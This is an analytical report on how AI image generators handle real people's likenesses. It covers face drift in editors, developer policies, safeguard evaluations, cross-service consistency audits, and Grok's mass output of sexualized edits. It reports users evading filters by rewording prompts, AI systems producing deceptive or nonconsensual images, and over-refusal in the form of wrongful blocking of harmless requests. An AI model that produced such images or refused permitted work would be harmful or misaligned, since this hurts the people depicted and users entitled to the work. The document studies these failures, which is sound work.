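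Adding demographic details can produce the opposite error. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* reports that in early 2024 Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers from the Second World War as racially diverse, and Meta's Imagine did the same with the American Founding Fathers. Unlike the soldiers, the Founding Fathers were particular people with known faces, so a measure meant to vary anonymous crowds gave them the wrong appearance.

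### Faces that change during editing

With a reference photo, the model starts from the right face but may not keep it. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors on photographs of celebrities and evaluated about a million images. Each photograph went through four edits in a row, such as a new hair color, then a hat. After each edit, software compared the face with other photographs of the same celebrity:

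drop = average over the four edits of (S<sub>0</sub> − S<sub>k</sub>) ÷ S<sub>0</sub>

For most models, similarity after each edit was on average between 22% and 33% lower than before editing. The average drop for Google's Nano Banana was 30% on one set of celebrities and 22% on the other. For Flux1-Dev, which its developer had optimized for generating pictures rather than editing them, it was more than 80% on both.

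Because the drop is an average, it can understate the change in the final picture. If similarity falls by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% after successive edits, the average is 25%, but the user ends up with the 40%. Still, a 30% drop doesn't necessarily make someone unrecognizable. In one of the two sets, the researchers kept only photographs with a starting similarity above 0.95, so a 30% drop would leave about 0.67, well above the 0.46 that Verma and colleagues used as the boundary between same and different people. The two studies may not be directly comparable, but most of these edited celebrities probably still looked like themselves.

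The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. Several changed the hair color when instructed to change only the hairstyle. Photographs of dark-skinned men and older people usually had the most unrequested changes. For hair edits with Nano Banana, the rate was 32 per 100 for dark-skinned men and 15 for dark-skinned women, the next-highest group. These figures come from 95 photographs of 16 men and 39 photographs of 15 women. An AI model counted the changes, and its results matched those of human annotators only about 80% of the time, so some of the changes may be counting errors.

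Nair and colleagues tracked hair, accessories and pose, but not skin tone. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, using 84 portraits from a research dataset rather than portraits of public figures. They had three open-weight editors apply 20 instructions to each portrait, including one to present the person as a politician leading the response to a crisis. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender. In the 5,040 results, skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of cases, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people.

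Two AI models made those judgments, and people saw a shift toward lighter skin about a third as large. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, the AI models' average ratings for a sample of 500 pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64, while people's were between 3.18 and 3.22. People's ratings also differed significantly between racial groups. Adding a written description of the person's features reduced unwanted changes of race, most of all for Black people, but also made the editor follow the instruction less fully.

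Some face-transfer methods lighten skin more than others. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) presents a method for transferring one person's face onto another's filmed performance, and reports that the method lightened skin in 88% of test pairs. Its results were furthest from the real skin tone for dark-skinned people. Three other face-transfer methods showed almost no average shift on the same test.

All these changes are accidental, but people also alter faces on purpose. In January 2026, US authorities arrested the civil rights activist Nekima Levy Armstrong after a protest at a church in Minnesota, and the Homeland Security secretary posted a photograph in which she looked composed. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version in which she was sobbing. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's watermark detector first identified the picture as altered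 with Google's AI tools, but later classified it as authentic. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that her skin also appeared darker. Unlike the imagined arrest picture, the White House version shows a real arrest and a recognizable woman. Her expression is false, but a check on names or identity would not detect that.

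### Is the wrong face a picture of the councillor?

The councillor's portrait has the opposite problem, because it puts the right name on the wrong face. It depicts the councillor only if a caption is enough for depiction, even without resemblance.

The politicians in the AlgorithmWatch audit differed on this. Those who saw their pictures were relieved that the generators had not produced realistic deepfakes, which suggests that they cared mostly about resemblance. Svenja Hahn joked that she had to ask herself how many Svenja Hahns there were. But Carola Rackete, a candidate for the Left party, thought realism didn't matter and said that generators should not output an image of a person without consent. By her standard, a picture made in response to someone's name concerns that person even if it doesn't look like them.

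Her view has some merit. If the name has led the model to draw an angry or threatening face, readers may get the wrong idea of the councillor's character as well as looks. But a rule based on names alone would cover far too much. Many people share a name, and the invented portrait uses nothing of the councillor's actual face.

It makes more sense to treat the picture and its caption together as a false statement about the councillor. Without the caption, the picture is of nobody in particular, and the same generic face might appear under several other names. The website that publishes it as the councillor's portrait therefore does more to cause the error than the publisher of the arrest picture, which already shows a recognizable prime minister. The service also contributes if it returns the face without saying that it is invented. In the GDELT Project's examples, DALL·E's reply for the Turkish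 president said that the picture did not specifically depict him, but the replies for Biden and the Obamas gave no such notice. (Whether the portrait counts as inaccurate personal data is a separate question under data-protection law.)

In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him in a still from a video, and Grok generated a face. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that such tools tend to invent facial details, so a clear picture may be useless for identifying anyone (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). The picture spread together with a name of unknown origin, which was not the agent's. Angry users targeted at least two men with that name, a newspaper publisher in Minnesota and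 a gun-shop owner in Missouri. The shop owner pointed out that he did not live in Minnesota or work for the immigration agency.

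## The rules developers set for depicting real people

A developer that wants to prevent the arrest picture can forbid all pictures of the prime minister or only pictures like that one. Rules on real people draw on four basic policies:

- **Refusal of all named people:** the service depicts no real person it recognizes, whatever the request.
- **Opt-out:** the service may depict a person unless that person objects.
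- **Opt-in:** the service may depict a person only if that person agrees.
- **Judgement by context:** the service decides from what the picture shows and how people are likely to understand it, whoever is in it.

Refusal, opt-out and opt-in depend on who is in the picture, while judgement by context depends on what is happening in it. A developer can combine judgement by context with any of the other three, and most of the rules below are combinations. The table shows what each policy would do on its own if it worked perfectly and nobody depicted had opted out or opted in.

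| Test case | Refusal of all | Opt-out | Opt-in | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest picture | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cartoon | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Advertisement | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked, if recognized as an advertisement |
| Wrong face | Blocked, if the service knows the name | Allowed | Blocked, if the service knows the name | Allowed |
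| Sexualized picture | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Only a policy of judging requests by context treats the arrest picture and the cartoon differently, but the service then has to guess what each picture is for. A picture of a basketball star holding a shoe, for example, could be an advertisement or a fan's poster. Pictures that give someone the wrong face are hard to prevent under any policy, because a request for a councillor's portrait looks harmless and few lists of names would include the councillor. A service could refuse every request containing a full name unless it had a record of that person's consent, but then a novelist couldn't ask for a portrait of an invented character with a full name.

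### DALL·E 3 and the attempt to block everyone

In 2023, OpenAI tried to keep public figures entirely out of the images its models generated. During a trial of an early version of DALL·E 3, people made more than 100,000 requests, and about 3,500 of the resulting images contained public figures, according to OpenAI's system card.

For the public launch, OpenAI combined several safeguards. ChatGPT, which passed requests to the image model, could refuse them. Software also compared the text with a blocklist that included specific public figures. ChatGPT then rewrote the prompts it accepted and removed the names of public figures. Finally, an output check removed any finished picture that contained a public figure.

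In OpenAI's examples of prompt rewriting, a general description replaces the person's name. "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "a political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and LeBron James as a jockey became a professional basketball player as a jockey. Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became "a well-respected elderly black politician" in the same suit. OpenAI also needed the output check because the early version sometimes drew the person anyway, and because vague prompts such as "a famous pop-star" or keywords that hinted at someone could also produce recognizable people.

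OpenAI tested the safeguards with two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote one set, which consisted entirely of requests for public figures. A face classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers examined the resulting pictures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's. The early version already had some safeguards, so the 2.5% measures how often those safeguards failed.

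A result of zero does not prove that the safeguards never fail. If each prompt produced one picture, a true failure rate of 0.6% would still produce no failures in about one test out of twenty:

(1 − 0.006)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.05

The other 500 prompts came from trial users, and OpenAI chose ones that had been likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, the image generation component refused 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so led to pictures without public figures. OpenAI notes that requests for public figures were less explicit in these prompts than in the synthetic ones, so some of the 62.8% of prompts refused may have come from people who didn't want a public figure. OpenAI did not report how many.

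Even with a perfect block on real people's faces, someone could still make something like the arrest picture. Testers found that a grainy security-camera style made invented scenes more convincing, and OpenAI's example shows a handcuffed man, no one in particular, leaving a burning building. If the picture were blurry enough, a publisher could add a caption naming him as the prime minister.

### The change in March 2025

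In March 2025, OpenAI replaced the block with an opt-out and began judging pictures by context. In its addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, it announced that it would allow pictures of adult public figures, who could ask not to be depicted. It would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and pictures of anyone that broke its rules on things like violence, hate and erotic content. OpenAI hoped the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

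The company was stricter about artistic style. The generator refused to imitate the style of any living artist, so a user could request a picture of a famous living painter but not one in that painter's style.

OpenAI also had a stricter rule for photographs than for names. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, a guidance page from July 2025, told users not to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. On paper, a user could therefore generate an image of the prime minister by name unless the prime minister had opted out, but needed the prime minister's consent before editing an uploaded photograph. The service usually cannot verify such consent, so the rule on photographs relied heavily on users' honesty.

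Judging requests by context leads to both images that violate OpenAI's policies and refusals of requests that the policies allow. OpenAI measured both kinds of mistake in its 2025 addendum. It turned thousands of attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards into an automated test, then ran the test with and without refusals by the chat model that receives the user's request.

| Safeguards in use | Failures to prevent violating output | Wrongful refusals |
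|---|---:|---:|
| Checks on prompts and finished pictures | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same checks plus chat model refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining safety failures but more than doubled wrongful refusals. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, wrongful refusals were much rarer, at 0.4% without the chat model's refusals and 0.7% with them. These figures cover all kinds of content, so they don't measure how often the system refused an acceptable cartoon of a politician.

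### The argument for an opt-out

Joanne Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, defended the change. She led OpenAI's work on model behavior at the time. Her argument on public figures, together with her more general remarks on restrictions, has roughly these steps:

1. People get real value from making pictures, including jokes and memes, and a company rarely notices the value that its restrictions destroy.
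2. If a company protects only some people from depiction, it has to decide who is important enough to protect.
3. Employees of an AI company should not make that decision, and the rules should apply equally to everyone, whatever their status.
4. The people whom a model can depict are able to decide for themselves.
5. The company should therefore offer an opt-out to anyone its model can depict.

The points about status are reasonable, but they don't favor an opt-out over an opt-in or a ban on depicting anyone, since both of those also treat people equally. The value of the pictures counts against a ban, but preferring an opt-out to an opt-in also requires assuming that people who say nothing have no objection. Jang doesn't defend that assumption. The best case for it is probably practical, because few public figures would ever register their consent, so an opt-in would prevent most of the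 pictures she wants to allow.

A public figure's failure to opt out is weak evidence of consent, though. About two weeks after the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) commented that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. A company can't tell which is true from the lack of a request.

An opt-out also leaves most of the work to the person depicted, who has to learn that the service exists, find out that it can produce their face, locate the form, and repeat the process for every other company with an image generator. The developer can more easily find out whom its model can depict, because it has the training data and can run tests. It could notify those people, but an opt-out doesn't require it to.

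Even with an opt-out, the company still has to make some judgments about people's status. OpenAI's 2025 guidance page offered the opt-out form to "public figures", so someone had to decide who counted as one. A reader of Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" people. A local councillor could fall between the two groups, and opting out of realistic depictions might not help if the model couldn't reproduce the councillor's face and generated a made-up one instead.

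Having to fill in a form matters less where context rules already apply. The singer shouldn't need one to prevent the sexualized picture, because OpenAI prohibits such pictures of anyone. The basketball star is more likely to need one, because a picture of an athlete with a product looks innocent.

Opt-out and opt-in policies both give politicians control over satire of themselves, which they have the most reason to dislike. With politicians, this veto is a bigger problem than the paperwork. A prime minister who opts out to prevent generated pictures of their arrest also prevents satirical cartoons, and under an opt-in policy those cartoons would need the prime minister's permission.

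### Opt-in likenesses in Sora

OpenAI chose an opt-in rule for depicting real people in Sora 2, a video generator released in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a launch policy that did not allow generating public figures from text. The policy also blocked other real people, except users who had consented through a feature called cameo.

OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete every video that included it, even other users' drafts. An optional setting restricted videos that made major changes to their appearance or put them in embarrassing situations. This setting is more useful than a single yes or no, since someone may be happy to appear in a friend's birthday video but not in a humiliating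 one.

By March 2026, users could also upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to videos made from these photographs than to characters. This is a weaker form of opt-in because OpenAI relied on the user's assurance of consent instead of getting it directly from the person pictured.

TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness during the invitation-only launch, even though OpenAI's policy required performers to opt in. Cranston raised the matter with SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and talent agencies on better protections.

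OpenAI's opt-in system for living people can't work for people who have died. After users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI and his estate called disrespectful, the company promised stronger safeguards for historical figures. It acknowledged a free speech interest in depicting them but said that representatives and estates could ask it not to use a person's likeness, which was in effect an opt-out. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear how it would decide who was a public or historical figure, which is the sort of decision Jang had wanted to avoid.

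OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026. It scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

### The checks in 2026

For still pictures, OpenAI now describes a system based mainly on context. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 appeared in April and OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 followed in September. Neither mentions a list of blocked names or the opt-out, though OpenAI may still use both. In Images 2.5, a request goes through these steps:

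1. Language models compare the request with OpenAI's policies. If they find a violation, the system refuses and the image model never receives the request.
2. A monitor, which is another AI model trained to reason about the policies, examines the text and any uploaded pictures. The system also considers them in combination, to detect malicious edits.
3. If the request passes, the image model produces a picture.
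4. The monitor examines the finished picture, and the user sees it only if the monitor finds no violation.

The sequence in Images 2.0 was similar, but its first check used text classifiers. Images 2.0 also introduced a thinking mode, which can reason and search the web before it makes a picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn many harmful requests into safe ones, so a user who asks for the arrest picture might get a harmless picture of the prime minister instead of a refusal.

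OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts it designed to provoke all kinds of policy violations. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture violated policy.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating pictures caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
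| Violating pictures missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The share of all pictures that broke the rules and got past the checks was about the same with thinking mode as without it. The checks caught a smaller share of the violating pictures made in thinking mode, but that mode produced far fewer of them.

The standard mode's results also show why OpenAI checks both the prompt and the picture. The picture check caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures and the prompt check caught 529. Both caught the same 469 pictures, the picture check alone caught another 129, and the prompt check alone caught another 60. If the two checks made mistakes independently, they would together have missed about 20 pictures:

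685 × (87 ÷ 685) × (156 ÷ 685) ≈ 20

They actually missed 27, which suggests that a picture that gets past one check is slightly more likely to get past the other. Adding more checks of the same kind may therefore help less than you would expect from their individual success rates.

The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the results don't mean that 22% of ordinary requests produce violating pictures. The test also combined all categories of harm, so it doesn't show how well the system protects real people.

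The card for Images 2.5 gives results by category, again for prompts meant to provoke violations. In the political category, the system showed the user an unsafe picture for 0.35% of prompts with the Sunburst model and 0.71% with the Flare model, compared with 1.06% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit counts of just one, two and three unsafe pictures in a test of 282 prompts. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant.

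Images of politicians can also fall under OpenAI's mixed category called "Other", which covers "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious figures and attempts to trick the system. The rates there were higher than in the political category, at 1.64% for Sunburst, 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0. OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people. It also lists religious satire as something to guard against in this category, although it had cited satire as a reason to loosen its rules in 2025.

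Neither 2026 card reports how often the system wrongly refuses acceptable requests, such as the cartoon. This is a serious omission, because a service that refused every request would show no unsafe pictures and get a perfect score. A test made up of prompts meant to provoke violations can't measure wrongful refusals. OpenAI's Sora 2 card does report errors of this kind. For sexual content involving someone's likeness, its output checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe material and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable material.

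### What users may ask for now

The checks are supposed to enforce written rules, and OpenAI's current rules focus on deception. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also prohibit defamation, harassment, impersonation and non-consensual intimate content. The arrest picture and the sexualized picture clearly violate these rules. The cartoon should be allowed because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but a political party that used it in an election could violate OpenAI's ban on political campaigning.

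It is less clear whether OpenAI's likeness rule covers the advertisement. A photorealistic picture of the basketball star with a product could make people think the star endorsed it. An obvious drawing probably would not, even if a company used it to sell shoes, so the rule doesn't cover all commercial use. It may not cover the portrait with the wrong face either, since the invented face isn't the councillor's likeness.

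Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) depends more on what the user intends. It forbids impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure "in order to deceive". If a comedian posts the arrest picture as a joke and many people believe it, the comedian could violate OpenAI's rule because the picture confused people, but not Google's rule on impersonation, because the comedian did not intend to deceive anyone. Neither company can reliably apply its rule from the prompt alone, since much depends on the caption and where the picture appears.

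Google also forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others". Read literally, this rule would cover the cartoon, since drawing a prime minister as a giant baby is an insult. Google says it may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit is much greater than the harm. A cartoonist might well qualify, but the policy leaves that decision to Google.

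Google's other pages suggest different standards. A help page with almost the same title, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without consent as an example of misuse, without requiring deception. Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, describes a filter that detects photorealistic celebrities in prompts and finished pictures. But *Enum ProminentPeople.Known*, a reference page for programmers, describes a setting that can allow or block prominent people and allows them by default. The pages may apply to different models or products, but they make it hard for a user to know what Google permits.

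Filters can also block people who have the subject's consent. In a Google forum post, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost described a video service that had a signed license from a celebrity. Google's system rejected the celebrity's photograph before generation began, and the reply on the forum referred the developer to a sales representative. This is one person's account of a preview video model, and the post doesn't include the license. But it illustrates why any opt-in system needs a way to record and recognize permission.

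People can complain to Google about an unwanted picture of themselves that someone made with the Gemini app. They must be at least 18, have a personal Google account, live in a supported region and verify their identity with a selfie. Google may then restrict or block the account of the user who made the picture. Removing the picture from the web requires a separate request, and Google doesn't present the complaints process as a way to opt out of future depictions.

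Adobe has a much simpler rule for its stock-picture marketplace. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) prohibits contributors of AI-generated work from using the names of real known people in prompts, titles or keywords. Contributors don't have to judge whether a picture is deceptive, but they can't submit the cartoon if they used the prime minister's name to make it. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a contributor may have typed the prompt into another company's generator, where Adobe can't see it.

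## How consistently deployed systems apply those rules

Consistency can mean three things here. A service is consistent over time if it treats the same request the same way on different days, so a generator that refuses the arrest picture on Monday and draws it on Tuesday is inconsistent. Two services are consistent with each other if they both allow or both refuse the same request. A service is consistent across people if its answer doesn't depend on whom the request names. A generator that refuses to show the prime minister under arrest but will show the leader of the opposition doesn't meet this standard.

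A service that blocks nothing is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make a service good. Some inconsistency is intentional. Companies write different rules and change them, and an opt-out is meant to treat people who object differently from people who don't. Outsiders can see that a service refused a request, but they usually have to guess why.

### The same prompts for 18 weeks

The best evidence on consistency over time comes from the 2024 US presidential election. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 prompts to three services every week from early August to the end of November, for a total of 18 rounds and 7,200 requests per service. The services were OpenAI's DALL·E 3, a generator from Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), and StarryAI, which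 used a modified version of the open-weight model SDXL.

The researchers wanted prompts that reflected what people were discussing, so they began with headlines from reputable and unreliable news sites. They used 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, and four Democrats Harris was considering as her running mate, including Tim Walz, whom she chose. Some of the eight had too little coverage, so in 54 of the 200 headlines the researchers replaced the name of the party's presidential candidate with the politician's. GPT-4o then turned each headline into a description of a photograph and wrote a second version with slightly different wording. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as one for Senator Mark Kelly giving a speech at a party dinner in Michigan.

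OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI 14.8%, and StarryAI none. OpenAI and Stability AI reached their similar rates in very different ways.

Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, about two weeks before the election. Then it began blocking roughly 64% of the 400 prompts, 85 times the previous week's rate, which implies that it had blocked only about three that week. The heavy blocking lasted until two weeks after the election and affected both parties. Stability AI blocked 96% of prompts about the four people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5% of prompts about the other four politicians.

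Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's policy that would explain this. A company might well decide to be more careful just before an election, but users had no way to know what the rule was. Someone who tested the service in mid-October would have concluded that it allowed nearly any picture of a candidate, but a test a week later would have led them to conclude that it allowed almost none. The blocking covered nearly every prompt about the candidates, including harmless ones, so many of the blocks were probably wrongful refusals.

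OpenAI blocked a steadier share of prompts overall, generally between 15% and 20% a week, but the prompts it blocked kept changing. About 82% of the prompts it blocked at least once got through in more than half of the weeks. Only one of the 400 prompts failed every time, a request for a photograph of Harris "staging a coup" against Biden.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Stability AI almost always treated the two versions of a prompt alike, but OpenAI treated them differently in 20% of cases. According to Greene and colleagues, when OpenAI blocked one version it blocked the other only 25% of the time. The paper's other numbers suggest that the 25% is actually the share of pairs with both versions blocked, out of all pairs with at least one blocked:

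both blocked ÷ (both blocked + 20%) = 25%, so both blocked ≈ 6.7% of all pairs

The 20% consists of about 10% in which OpenAI blocked only the original and 10% in which it blocked only the reworded version. If it blocked one version, the chance that it blocked the other was therefore about 40%:

6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 10) ≈ 40%

That is better than 25%, but still means that a user with a blocked prompt could often succeed by rephrasing it slightly.

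Prompts that succeeded rarely produced a picture of the politician, though, because OpenAI rewrote prompts much more consistently than it blocked them. A request for Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, became a request for "a male public figure". Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, mostly because "Vance" had become a first name. The rewriting therefore protected politicians fairly reliably, even though users couldn't predict which requests would be refused.

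The two companies also rarely blocked the same prompt. Of the requests that at least one of them blocked, both blocked about 10%, if this figure has the same meaning as the 25% above. Two services that blocked requests at random, at the same overall rates, would have done nearly as well:

(17.0% × 14.8%) ÷ (17.0% + 14.8% − 17.0% × 14.8%) ≈ 9%

This is partly because Stability AI blocked almost nothing for 14 of the 18 weeks. But the result also means that users could infer very little from one service's refusal about whether the other would refuse.

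The researchers counted refusals and rewritten prompts but did not check whether the pictures resembled the politicians. StarryAI accepted every request for Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, but may have invented a face for him. The audit also predates OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to allow public figures, so its percentages don't describe current services. It still shows that a single day's test can be misleading. If a service blocks a prompt in 6 weeks out of 18, two out of three people who test it once will find that the prompt works.

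### The same scene on different services

Most other tests took place only once, or nearly so. They can compare services and people but reveal little about consistency over time.

In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, tested 40 prompts about the US election on four services. Half asked for Trump or Biden in compromising situations, such as Trump sitting sadly in a jail cell. The other half asked for false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster. If a plain request didn't work, the researchers reworded it to try to evade the safeguards. In 41% of the 160 tests, the service produced a realistic picture that the researchers judged could mislead people.

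| Service | Failures, candidates | Failures, voting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 0% | 75% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% |

(The 30% for DreamStudio is derived from its overall failure rate of 35%.) ChatGPT and Image Creator blocked every picture of the two candidates but often produced fake evidence about voting. DreamStudio's fairly low rates are misleading. It rarely refused a request, but many of its pictures had obvious errors, and the researchers did not count those pictures as failures. A model that made better images under the same rules would have scored worse.

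By late 2025, services differed even more in how they treated public figures. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, accepted the requests for all fifteen. Meta AI refused only the request for Taylor Swift. ChatGPT accepted about half, including those for Harris, Vance and every candidate for mayor of New York. Sora showed only people with a cameo, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

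ChatGPT's results may only look inconsistent across people. OpenAI had an opt-out by then, and some of the people ChatGPT refused to depict may have used it. A filter may have blocked others by mistake. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, which makes the policy hard to judge. Also, a picture of a politician at a protest could be a joke, an illustration or a fake news photo, so neither generating it nor refusing to is clearly a mistake.

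The Tow Center had previously found Gemini among the most restrictive services it tested. After Google released a new image model in October 2025, Gemini produced realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Musk, Swift and the politician Andrew Cuomo. Grok and Meta AI generated images meant to show Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but got his face wrong. A count of refusals would record both results as a lack of restrictions, even though neither service produced his likeness.

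In February 2026, NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation, asked three image generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of five politicians. According to AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026), Grok made convincing fakes of all five and ChatGPT made none. Gemini refused to show Donald Trump with Epstein but showed the other four, Benjamin Netanyahu, Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Keir Starmer, with him at parties, on a beach and aboard a private jet.

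Gemini's answers are the clearest example in these tests of a system treating people inconsistently. A ban on Trump's name can't easily explain them, because Gemini had depicted him at a protest four months earlier. Google may have added a rule about Trump and Epstein in particular, or the refusal may not have recurred on another day. In either case, the other four politicians had less protection from the same false suggestion. Fake pictures of Epstein with Mamdani and his mother had already received millions of views on X, and researchers found Google's invisible watermark in them.

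NewsGuard and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested only requests they considered harmful, so the fact that ChatGPT refused every request for the Epstein pictures doesn't show whether it would also refuse the cartoon. Greene and colleagues used many harmless prompts but didn't sort them by whether each company's rules allowed them.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The tests above used a few hundred prompts at most. Grok's image-editing feature showed what can happen when millions of people use a service with weak restrictions.

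Grok has its own account on X, and people can make requests by mentioning it in a reply. On December 24, 2025, Musk announced that users could now have it edit pictures on X. Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that users could do this to other people's pictures without the poster's permission or knowledge. They didn't need to name the person in the picture or upload a photograph, because the photograph was already in the post. The account then published the result as a public reply.

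Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

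For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 of the account's images from December 25 to January 1, along with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. It used one of Google's AI models to classify the images and checked 100 of them by hand. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Almost all the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone who had not written the original post.

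Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, or about 1,200. Bouchaud identified more than 350 different public figures, and about a third were politicians, including Macron, Starmer and Narendra Modi. Most of the other images probably showed ordinary users or influencers with small followings, although the 6% covers only images of people Google's model recognized.

The 6% is the share of all images that showed public figures, and their share of the sexualized images may have been different. The people who appeared most often were Trump, Musk and four male footballers, whereas most of the people in minimal clothing were women. Nobody has published a count of sexualized pictures of famous women from this period. Conger and colleagues found musicians and actresses among the women whose pictures users had altered, so sexualized pictures like the one of the singer existed.

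Three other estimates concern the number of sexualized images:

- Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, examined the account's images for 24 hours on January 5 and 6. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that she counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized.
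- The New York Times had one AI model find images of women among 525,000 posted from January 1 to 7, and another decide which images were sexual. Reporters checked a selection. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, starting on December 29. It found 12,995 sexualized images of men, women or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, or about 3 million images in total.

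The Times's figure of 1.8 million and the Center's figure of 3 million differ mainly because of what each group counted. The Times included only women and aimed for a cautious minimum, while the Center included everyone and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The Center also covered a slightly longer period. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the sampling error in a random sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point in either direction.

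Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 190,000 images a day, but the Times' total works out to about 490,000 a day. She may have seen only part of the account's output, so her 85% may not apply to all of it.

The estimates measure how much sexualized material the account published, not how many people were depicted without their consent. The Center's definition, for example, covers people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing or coated in fluid meant to look sexual, so it also counts images of invented women and of women who asked for bikini pictures of themselves. The number of images that violated someone's consent must therefore be lower, by an unknown amount.

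### Whether xAI's changes worked

X first limited picture generation and editing by the Grok account to paying users, on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). On January 14, it announced that it had taken measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The same day, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow topless pictures of imaginary adults but not real ones, in a post reproduced in Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026).

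On the public account, the share of images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Since the share had fallen by the day of the announcement, xAI had probably introduced some of the restrictions earlier. The payment requirement may also have helped by changing who made requests. Paying users accounted for 22% of the images before the requirement and virtually all of them afterwards.

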